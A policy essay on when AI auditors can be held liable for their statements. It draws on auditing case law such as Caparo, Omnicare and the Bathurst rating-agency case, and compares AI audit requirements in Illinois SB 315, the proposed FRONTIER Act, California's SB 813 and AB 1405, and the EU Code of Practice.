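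Britain's House of Lords also looked at the purpose of the statement in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, and then taken over the company. It alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Caparo's allegations were true, and still decided that the auditors owed it no duty of care. The law required the audit so that shareholders could collectively oversee the company, not so that investors, including existing shareholders like Caparo, could decide whether to buy shares.

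Lord Bridge said that for such a duty to exist, the person making the statement must know that it will reach the claimant, or an identifiable group that includes the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction. They must also know that the claimant is very likely to rely on it. He quoted an earlier judgment about a man who invested £2,000 after accountants showed him a company's accounts, and another £200 after two months with the company. The earlier judge thought the accountants' duty covered the £2,000 but not the £200.

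By analogy, suppose the AI agent's auditor knows that a certain insurer will use the report to price cover for build 7.3. If a misplaced decimal point leads the insurer to charge too little, the insurer has a plausible claim against the auditor. Its claim is much weaker if it uses the same report a year later to insure build 8.0. A customer who finds the report on the developer's website is in a position similar to Caparo's.

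An auditor who knows more about how the client will use the result can lose the protection of this rule. In *Galoo Ltd v Bright Grahame Murray*, an English case from the 1990s, a buyer's claim could proceed because the auditors knew that the sale agreement used their client's accounts to calculate the price. *Liability of auditors* (Huntley and Mirchandani, 1996) cites *ADT Ltd. v. BDO Binder Hamlyn* (1995) as further evidence that the House of Lords decision would not always protect auditors from third parties.

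These limits apply to financial loss. Lord Bridge stressed that the duty to avoid injuring people or damaging their property is separate. If an AI agent controlled hospital equipment, its auditor could not safely assume that injured patients would face the same obstacles as an investor who lost money.

### When a wrong opinion creates liability

Even someone with a right to rely on an opinion may have no claim when it turns out to be wrong. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a case against a company that provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. Omnicare had stated in a share offering document that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the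 stated belief was therefore an untrue statement of fact.

The Court disagreed. If a chief executive says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, the statement is false if a competitor has just introduced a better one, even if she has not heard of it. If she says she believes that they have the highest resolution, she has truthfully described her belief and admitted that she may be wrong. But the Supreme Court of the United States identified three ways in which an opinion can still create liability. All three could arise with Claim D:

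- The speaker does not hold the opinion. For example, the auditor calls the safeguards adequate but privately thinks the filter is too weak.
- The opinion contains a false statement of fact. The auditor writes that the safeguards are adequate "because the filter is on for every customer", but it is off for some of them.
- The speaker leaves out important facts about the basis of the opinion, and so misleads a reasonable reader. The auditor has only read the developer's description of the filter, but readers would assume that somebody had tested it.

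The third does not require the speaker to disclose every fact that points the other way. The pension funds alleged that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned about a contract, but an undisclosed doubt does not automatically make an opinion misleading. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had left out something that mattered to investors.

The decision interprets a law on share sales, under which buyers need not prove intent to deceive. It does not replace the ordinary duty of care that an auditor owes to a client. In *A Matter of Opinion*, Griggs, Mixter and Rissier (2016) apply the decision to financial auditors. They argue, in the auditors' favour, that even the sentence "We conducted our audits in accordance with" the required standards is an opinion, because the standards call for judgement at almost every step. They acknowledge that courts have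 disagreed about this. All three are partners in a law firm, and Rissier's work includes defending companies against lawsuits.

Their argument is convincing for a phrase such as "professional scepticism", which two auditors could interpret differently, but it does not cover a statement such as "We computed the hash of the model's weights." Auditors might still try to reduce their responsibility by writing "in our opinion, the logs came from build 7.3." Relying parties should reject that wording when the auditor could have checked the fact. If they accept it, they may have to prove that the auditor left out the basis for the opinion, rather than just that the build number was wrong.

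### Ratings that come from a model

In *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia, an appeal court, considered an opinion based on a mathematical model. ABN AMRO had designed complicated investment notes, and the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's had given them its highest rating, AAA. Local councils in New South Wales bought the notes from 2006 and lost most of their money in the financial crisis.

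The court held that the agency owed the councils a duty of care. The rating implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had formed it with reasonable care, but neither was true. Among other failings, the agency had accepted an important market volatility figure from the bank without calculating it independently. The agency's disclaimers did not protect it from liability.

The agency did not know which investors would buy the notes, but it knew that the rating was for people deciding whether to buy these particular notes. An annual audit of a company's accounts has no such specific purpose, so the decision is compatible with the one about Caparo.

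An AI auditor who reports on Claim C is in a similar position to the agency if the developer wants the report for customers deciding whether to buy the agent. The developer supplies the estimate that the agent will lack permissions for 10% of tasks. If the auditor repeats this estimate without checking the customer records and it proves wrong, calling the conclusion an opinion may do little to protect the auditor. If the auditor checked the records and found them consistent with 10%, the error is not in itself evidence of negligence.

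### What a certification body owes to the public

Certification bodies have faced similar claims over physical injury. *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a fraud by the French company PIP, which made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had assessed PIP's quality system under the EU's rules on medical devices. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected the factory without warning or examined PIP's business records.

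The court decided that a certification body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that the certification body's work was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to determine whether they could claim damages.

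Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. But in 2020, in another case about PIP's implants, it accepted that a certification body could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. French courts found TÜV negligent in other patients' lawsuits. Courts reached different results on the same certificates, depending on national law and the evidence about what TÜV should have noticed.

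AI certification bodies can expect similar uncertainty. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who follows the normal programme may have no duty to search for hidden versions of a model. But if an employee reports that the developer sells a different model from the one it showed the auditor, the auditor would be unwise to continue with the normal programme.

### What stays with the developer

An auditor's mistake does not relieve the developer of its own responsibility. Griggs and colleagues note that a company's management remains responsible for its accounts even if the auditor helps draft them. By analogy, the AI developer remains responsible for the agent, its claims about the agent, and the completeness of the logs.

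The developer must also tell the auditor the truth. Blackier and Paskell-Mede point out that management's duty to do so can complicate a client's claim against its auditor. For example, a developer that deleted incriminating logs would have difficulty blaming the auditor for not noticing.

Customers and insurers are in a different position because they did not take part in the deception. If the developer also forged its scheduling records and a careful auditor would have noticed nothing wrong, an auditor whose only duty was to take due care would not be responsible. Under the classical rule, however, an auditor who certified without qualification that the developer carried out exactly 1,000 runs would still be responsible for the false number. The earlier wording for Claim A avoids this by attributing the claim of completeness to the developer.

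If there are warning signs, the auditor may share the blame. The managers of Fred Stern & Co. had falsified the books, but Cardozo did not excuse the accountants, who had already found errors of about $304,000 in an inventory of $347,000 and learned that the company had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks. For the agent's auditor, a scheduling system that shows 1,012 runs when the developer has supplied only 1,000 logs would be a similar warning.

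How much deception an auditor should detect also depends on what the auditor has promised. At AAL-1, the auditor assumes that the company is mostly truthful, so a reader cannot reasonably expect the audit to uncover a skilled forgery. But the auditor must state this assumption prominently and stop relying on it after finding evidence that the company has lied.

### What disclaimers can do

Auditors use two kinds of disclaimer. One describes the scope of the audit, as in "We did not test the agent on shared drives." The other determines who bears the loss if the auditor was careless but gives readers no information about the agent, as in "We accept no responsibility to anyone except our client."

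*The Audit Report and Auditors' Duty of Care to Third Parties* (2003, updated 2018), guidance from the English accountancy body ICAEW, recommends a disclaimer for auditors who want to limit their liability to outsiders. The disclaimer states that the report is only for the company's shareholders as a body, and that the auditor accepts no responsibility to anyone except them and the company. ICAEW issued the guidance after the Scottish case *Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman* suggested that auditors who did not disclaim responsibility might be taking it on by default. In *Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton*, an English judge later dismissed a bank's claim because the audit reports contained a disclaimer of this type. He thought users of such reports were commercially sophisticated and could be expected to understand it.

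Disclaimers are less dependable against consumers. In Caparo, the House of Lords discussed two earlier claims by people who had bought houses in reliance on careless valuations. The buyers had paid the surveyors' fees, although the surveyors worked for the lenders. The surveyors owed the buyers a duty of care, and a law on unfair contracts made the disclaimers invalid. By analogy, a disclaimer might defeat a claim from a large insurer but not one from a family that paid extra for an "independently audited" AI assistant.

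Auditors can also undo a disclaimer by acting inconsistently with it, which ICAEW warns them against. ICAEW also reminds them that a disclaimer does not reduce their duties to the client. It suggests that an outsider who wants to rely on the work agree with the auditor on what the auditor will do. The agent's insurer should do this. It could pay the auditor to accept responsibility to it for the accuracy of the facts in Annex 1 and for taking due care in estimating the failure rate. The public cannot negotiate such an agreement, so disclaimers weaken public audits more than private ones.

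### Strict responsibility or a duty of care

Holding auditors liable for every error can expose them to expected losses larger than their fees, though it may seem to protect readers most. Suppose an auditor charges $400,000 to confirm that the agent's filter is on for all 500 of its customers, each of whom could lose $1 million if it is not. If there is a 0.2% chance that the statement is wrong and every customer suffers the full loss, the expected cost to a strictly liable auditor is $1 million, or two and a half times the fee.

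The auditor could charge more, buy insurance, or say less. The cheapest option is to say less, by certifying only that the filter was on in the 500 settings files the developer provided on 6 November. Readers can rely on this statement, but they have to work out for themselves whether the files were genuine and whether anyone has changed the settings since. Under strict responsibility, few auditors would say anything about Claim D.

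A duty of care leaves room for Claim D, but it may also protect poor work. Courts usually compare a professional's work with what competent colleagues would have done. AI auditors have not agreed on how many runs are enough or how hard to try to elicit bad behaviour, so a careless auditor can often find a colleague who does the same. Such disagreement also protects financial auditors, even though they have detailed standards. Griggs and colleagues quote a judge who observed that many auditing standards are general or subjective and reasonable professionals often disagree about how to apply them.

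An AI auditor can make its duty of care more demanding by publishing a plan before the work starts. If the plan for the agent includes testing the alerts on a Saturday and the auditor skips that test, the insurer will not need to prove what other auditors would have done.

Strict responsibility suits facts that the auditor claims to have checked, and a duty of care suits estimates and opinions.

### The argument from rating agencies

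Neither kind of responsibility will have much effect if auditors profit from being lenient. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, makes this argument against a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Fathom wants governments to set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part would receive partial protection from liability. Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects this to fail for the following reasons:

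1. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers.
2. A strict verifier would lose business to a more lenient one.
3. The penalties for leniency would come late and would be small compared with the lost business.
4. Verifiers would therefore do the minimum that the rules required, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If an employee of one agency thought a package of loans did not deserve an AAA rating, the bank could take it to another agency. His second example is financial auditors, such as the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron collapsed, but he says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers,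 because an AI system may harm people other than its buyer, whereas people who buy a building do not want it to burn down.

The Australian case supports his point about delay, because the appeal court ruled about eight years after the first councils bought their notes. By then, the agency had earned fees from many other ratings.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against these incentives. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and standard terms of engagement would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before taking certain roles. A nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them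 less dependent on developers.

One possible solution is to assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. But a supervisor could give more assignments to auditors whose estimates have proved accurate, so that they compete on accuracy instead of leniency. This would work for estimates of the agent's failure rate, which the supervisor could check against later logs, but not for forecasts of catastrophes, which are too rare to show whose forecasts are accurate.

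The comparison with rating agencies is also more persuasive for opinions than for facts. A developer can probably find an auditor who will call the agent's risk "low" instead of "moderate", but will have more trouble finding one who will certify 1,000 clean runs when the logs show 20 failures, because anyone with access to the logs could expose the lie. Scholl's argument is a strong reason not to reduce a developer's liability in exchange for a favourable opinion from an auditor it chose, but a weaker reason to do without audits, since the developer has an even greater interest in a favourable result.

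### The case for safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for safety research and auditing done in good faith. Auditors would qualify only if they followed established best practices, and the protection would have to avoid creating a "liability gap".

The case for protecting auditors is that the most useful statements are also the riskiest to sign. A small nonprofit that gives an honest estimate of an agent's failure rate could face a lawsuit for more than its annual budget. Even if it would win, the legal costs might deter it from giving an estimate. Safe harbours could also protect evaluators from developers, for example if developers promised not to sue people who probe their products' weaknesses in good faith.

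An audit could create a liability gap if it reduced everyone's responsibility. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's records after an audit. If the developer is protected because it passed the audit, as it might be under a scheme like Fathom's, and the auditor because it followed the rules, the customer may have nobody to sue. Safe harbours for auditors should therefore leave the developer's liability intact.

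Critics could also object that the condition is either too vague or unnecessary. AI auditing has few established best practices, so a court might not know what an auditor had to do to qualify. Once such practices exist, an auditor who follows them will usually have taken due care and will need little extra protection. This objection has some force, but a safe harbour can still be useful if its conditions are easy to check, because a court can then dismiss a weak claim before a long and expensive trial.

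Scholl's argument suggests another danger, that auditors who can qualify by completing a checklist will compete to complete it cheaply. A narrower safe harbour would reduce this risk. It could cover only estimates and opinions for which the auditor had published a plan, followed it, and disclosed the evidence and any payments from the developer. It would not cover certified facts, insincere opinions, or cases where the auditor had ignored warning signs. It would protect the auditor if the forecast in Claim C proved wrong, but not if the auditor had named the wrong build, misplaced a decimal point or skipped the weekend alerts.

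## What laws and agreements ask auditors to state

A law can settle some disputes about responsibility in advance by prescribing who signs, what they must state, which criteria they must use, how sure they must be, and who pays if the statement is wrong. Most laws and agreements on AI audits leave at least one of these unspecified.

### The state of the law in late 2026

Illinois was the first American state to require large AI developers to undergo third-party audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its law, SB 315, requires the audits starting in 2028. *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo, reports that early drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required annual audits, but that lawmakers removed the requirement.

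In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for designating "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationally. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California congressman, called for a committee vote in September.

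The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares these texts with two older laws: New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms.

| Instrument | Who signs | What they must state | Criteria | Level of confidence | Liability |
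|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Nobody has to sign, but an independent auditor does the calculation | Selection rates and impact ratios (fact) | Formulas in the city's rules, with no pass mark | None | Penalties for the employer |
| Digital Services Act | The audit firm | Whether the platform complied (opinion) | The platform's legal obligations | Reasonable assurance | Fines for the platform |
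| Illinois SB 315 | The lead auditor | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and how good its internal controls are (mostly opinion) | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Undefined | Penalties for the developer |
| California SB 813 | Undefined | Undefined | Methods that the verifier proposes | Undefined | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | The registered auditor | That the audit followed the law (fact and opinion) | The law's rules for auditors | No assurance about the AI system | Removal from the registry |
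| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The lead auditor | Whether the developer "substantially complied" (mostly opinion) | The developer's own framework | Undefined | Penalties for the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The licensed verifier's lead assessor | Whether safeguards are adequate (opinion that relies on estimates) | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Adequate to "ensure" this | Loss of licence for the verifier, penalties for the developer |
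| EU Code of Practice | The developer reports the evaluators' results | Results of model evaluations and security reviews (fact, estimate and opinion) | The Code's expectations for evaluators | Undefined | The developer remains responsible for complying with the AI Act |

### A ratio in New York, an opinion in Europe

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use automated tools to screen candidates have needed a bias audit no more than a year old. The auditor calculates the share of candidates that the tool selects from each sex and ethnic group, then divides each share by the highest one to get the group's impact ratio. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

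Any competent auditor with the same records would get 0.8, so this figure could go into a strict certificate. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 0.8 is fair, because the city set no pass mark. An employer can satisfy the audit requirement whether its tool's ratio is 0.3 or 0.95.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18, so job applicants could rarely find the precise kind of statement the law prescribes. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

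Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit firm concludes with reasonable assurance whether the platform complied, and its opinion may be positive, positive with comments, or negative. One of the platform's obligations is to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as the spread of illegal content. The audit firms that Brown described lacked criteria for judging this, because the law specified how confident they had to be but not what an effective measure had to achieve.

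Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with the European ones. Both require companies to show an outside auditor that their procedures work in practice, but Illinois did not specify a level of assurance.

### Illinois: has the developer followed its own framework?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains these duties and several others.

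The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit".

An auditor cannot certify most of these results in the strict sense. Suppose a developer's framework requires 40 tests before each release, and staff skip one. An auditor can certify that 39 tests took place. Whether the developer "substantially complied" depends on how much the missing test mattered, and the Act does not define the phrase.

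The developer must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, and the auditor checks whether the developer did what it described. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is adequate, so Claim D is outside the audit unless the framework contains criteria for adequate safeguards.

An ordinary customer may also learn little about Claims B and C from the audit. The Act concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that deletes the wrong files in 0.3% of tasks may never cause harm near that scale, but an insurer would still want to know about the deletions.

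Auditors may still have to assess estimates, because another part of Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model's risk is "very low", an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to consider whether the announcement was misleading. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would examine the developer's grounds for the rating, much as an accountant examines the grounds for a depreciation charge.

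The Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" leaves unclear how sure the auditor must be. In American accounting, the phrase usually means the standards for auditing financial statements, which were not written for AI safety frameworks. One AI auditor might read the phrase as requiring reasonable assurance, while another might do less work and give limited assurance, and both would sign a report "certifying" the results.

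An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, dealt better with vague frameworks. As *AI Audits* explains, it would have required auditors to identify passages in a developer's safety protocol that were too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied. SB 315 does not require this, but an auditor can still report such passages.

The Act prescribes no exact words for the signature, so the lead auditor can separate the facts from the opinion:

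> I certify that Annex 1 accurately describes the procedures we performed and what we found. In our opinion, given with reasonable assurance, the developer substantially complied with Section 10 during 2028. Annex 2 explains how we interpreted "substantially" and lists the one required test the developer did not perform. We express no opinion on whether the developer's framework is adequate or on the probability of a catastrophe.

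The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but it may redact both the published version and the state's copy to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The developer may also forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents, so the auditor should keep enough evidence to support the opinion or disclose that the restrictions prevented this.

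Under the Act's independence rules, a developer may pay its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define this term, so it is unclear, for example, whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, with which it has a joint business group.

The version of the Illinois Act that the state Senate passed sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, and only from the developer. Members of the public have no right to sue under the Act but keep their rights under other laws. An auditor who names the wrong model would therefore face ordinary claims for negligence or fraud, which are difficult for those who relied on the audit to bring.

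### The FRONTIER Act: do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for two kinds of examination. The first is an annual compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its wording is almost the same as in Illinois, including the signature "certifying the results". But the auditor would check only whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether it made misleading statements about risk. The government would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

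For the second examination, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. It would judge whether their framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

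A verifier cannot establish this as fact. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits in a year, and a catastrophe would cause $2 trillion in damage. In a simple comparison of expected values, the benefits outweigh the risk if the probability of a catastrophe is below 1%. One expert puts it at 0.2%, for an expected loss of $4 billion, and would approve the model. Another puts it at 3%, for an expected loss of $60 billion, and would not. A year without a catastrophe would not show who was right.

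Comparing benefits with risks also involves preferences, which a verifier has no special authority to decide for the public. The benefits may go mainly to the developer and its customers, while other people bear the risk. The government should set the acceptable level of risk, and verifiers should report whether the evidence supports a claim that the developer has met it.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers would propose their own tests and methods for the Department of Commerce to approve, and would have to keep them up to date. Being able to update them is an advantage when a model can change several times a year. But two approved verifiers could use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same developer, so readers would need to compare the methods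 before comparing the conclusions.

The bill is unusually strict about mistakes. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it found that models the verifier had approved did not achieve acceptable mitigation, even if the verifier had worked carefully. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not apply it. In effect, the bill applies the classical rule for certificates to an opinion.

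Such a rule could make verifiers defensive. A verifier worried about its licence has a reason to list every conceivable weakness and recommend an expensive remedy for each, so that it can later show it warned of the one that mattered. The most serious problem might be hard to find among 200 minor ones. It would be better to revoke a licence for unsupported opinions, concealed doubts or skipped work, and to treat a wrong estimate as a reason to investigate.

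Other provisions would make the verifier's opinion more useful. The verifier would report at least every six months, describe any limits on its access, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unwelcome one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that the bill prohibits material misrepresentations in a report or opinion. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily restrict the model.

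The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit obligations on developers for catastrophic risk, and the summary lists Illinois SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passes the bill in this form, the Illinois audits may never take place.

### California: choosing auditors before criteria

SB 813 originally would have given auditors criteria. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have published "minimum compliance" standards, covering what the law required, and "advanced safety" standards, identifying systems that substantially exceeded it. The software industry group BSA said amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the provisions directing the state to develop these standards. BSA welcomed the changes but still considered the bill premature.

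The enacted text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how to choose verification organisations and when to suspend them. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. Applicants must describe their expertise and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency may suspend or terminate an organisation's designation if it misrepresents something important in an audit report.

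The law does not specify what a verification organisation must state about an AI system. One organisation might confirm that a developer followed its framework and another might give an opinion on whether the agent's safeguards were adequate, yet both could advertise the same state designation. The state must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but customers who see only the designation may still mistake it for an endorsement.

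If someone claims in court that an AI system caused harm, an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer with a favourable audit can still lose. The law is unclear about which standards will count. It directs the agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups to help identify them, but no longer requires it to write standards for AI systems.

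AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that companies need in order to comply with state AI law. Each audit report must include a signed, dated statement that the auditor followed the law's rules. Auditors who break those rules can lose their registration.

This signed statement concerns the audit, not the AI system, so it could be true even if the report found that the agent's filter had failed. Part of it is factual, such as whether the auditor gave the developer a report, but part requires judgement, because auditors must not have an interest or relationship that would "reasonably be expected" to impair their independence. Advertisements for AI audits must show the auditor's registration number, which a customer could mistake for evidence that the product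 is safe.

The governor also assembled an expert group to address some of these gaps. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported in October 2026 that the group was due to make recommendations in November. The group was to consider whether California should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful AI systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Such standards could restore much of what the legislature removed from SB 813, particularly if they required auditors to state their criteria and level of assurance.

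Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in the same report that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. That is a good reason to set the minimum carefully. If California required only a signed report, an auditor could comply with a page of vague approval. Requiring the number of runs, the definition of failure and the range of the estimate would make even a reluctant auditor give readers something they could check.

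### Voluntary commitments in Europe and the United States

The EU's Code of Practice focuses more on evidence than on verdicts. According to *AI Audits*, developers that sign the Code agree to include any available results from independent evaluators and security reviewers in a "Model Report", or to explain why there are none. Under the Code, evaluators should be qualified, have enough access and resources, and work without interference. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

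The evaluators' results can include facts, estimates and opinions. Because the developer puts these results into its own report, it should quote the evaluators' conclusions with their limits instead of summarising them. Following the Code does not prove that a developer has complied with the AI Act, and a good test result does not count under the Code as a finding that the model's risk is acceptable.

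The White House accord of September 2026 is less specific. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An agreement to have an auditor does not determine whether the auditor will check compliance with a company's framework, judge its safeguards or estimate its risk. A company could keep the agreement by hiring an auditor only to confirm that its board committee had met. Each company and its auditor could settle what the audit will cover in a published engagement letter that names the criteria and the level of assurance.

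Nearly 30 countries have also supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a national one. Countries could agree sooner on what an auditor's report must disclose, such as which build was tested, which tests were run and the terms of the auditor's access, because they would not first have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.
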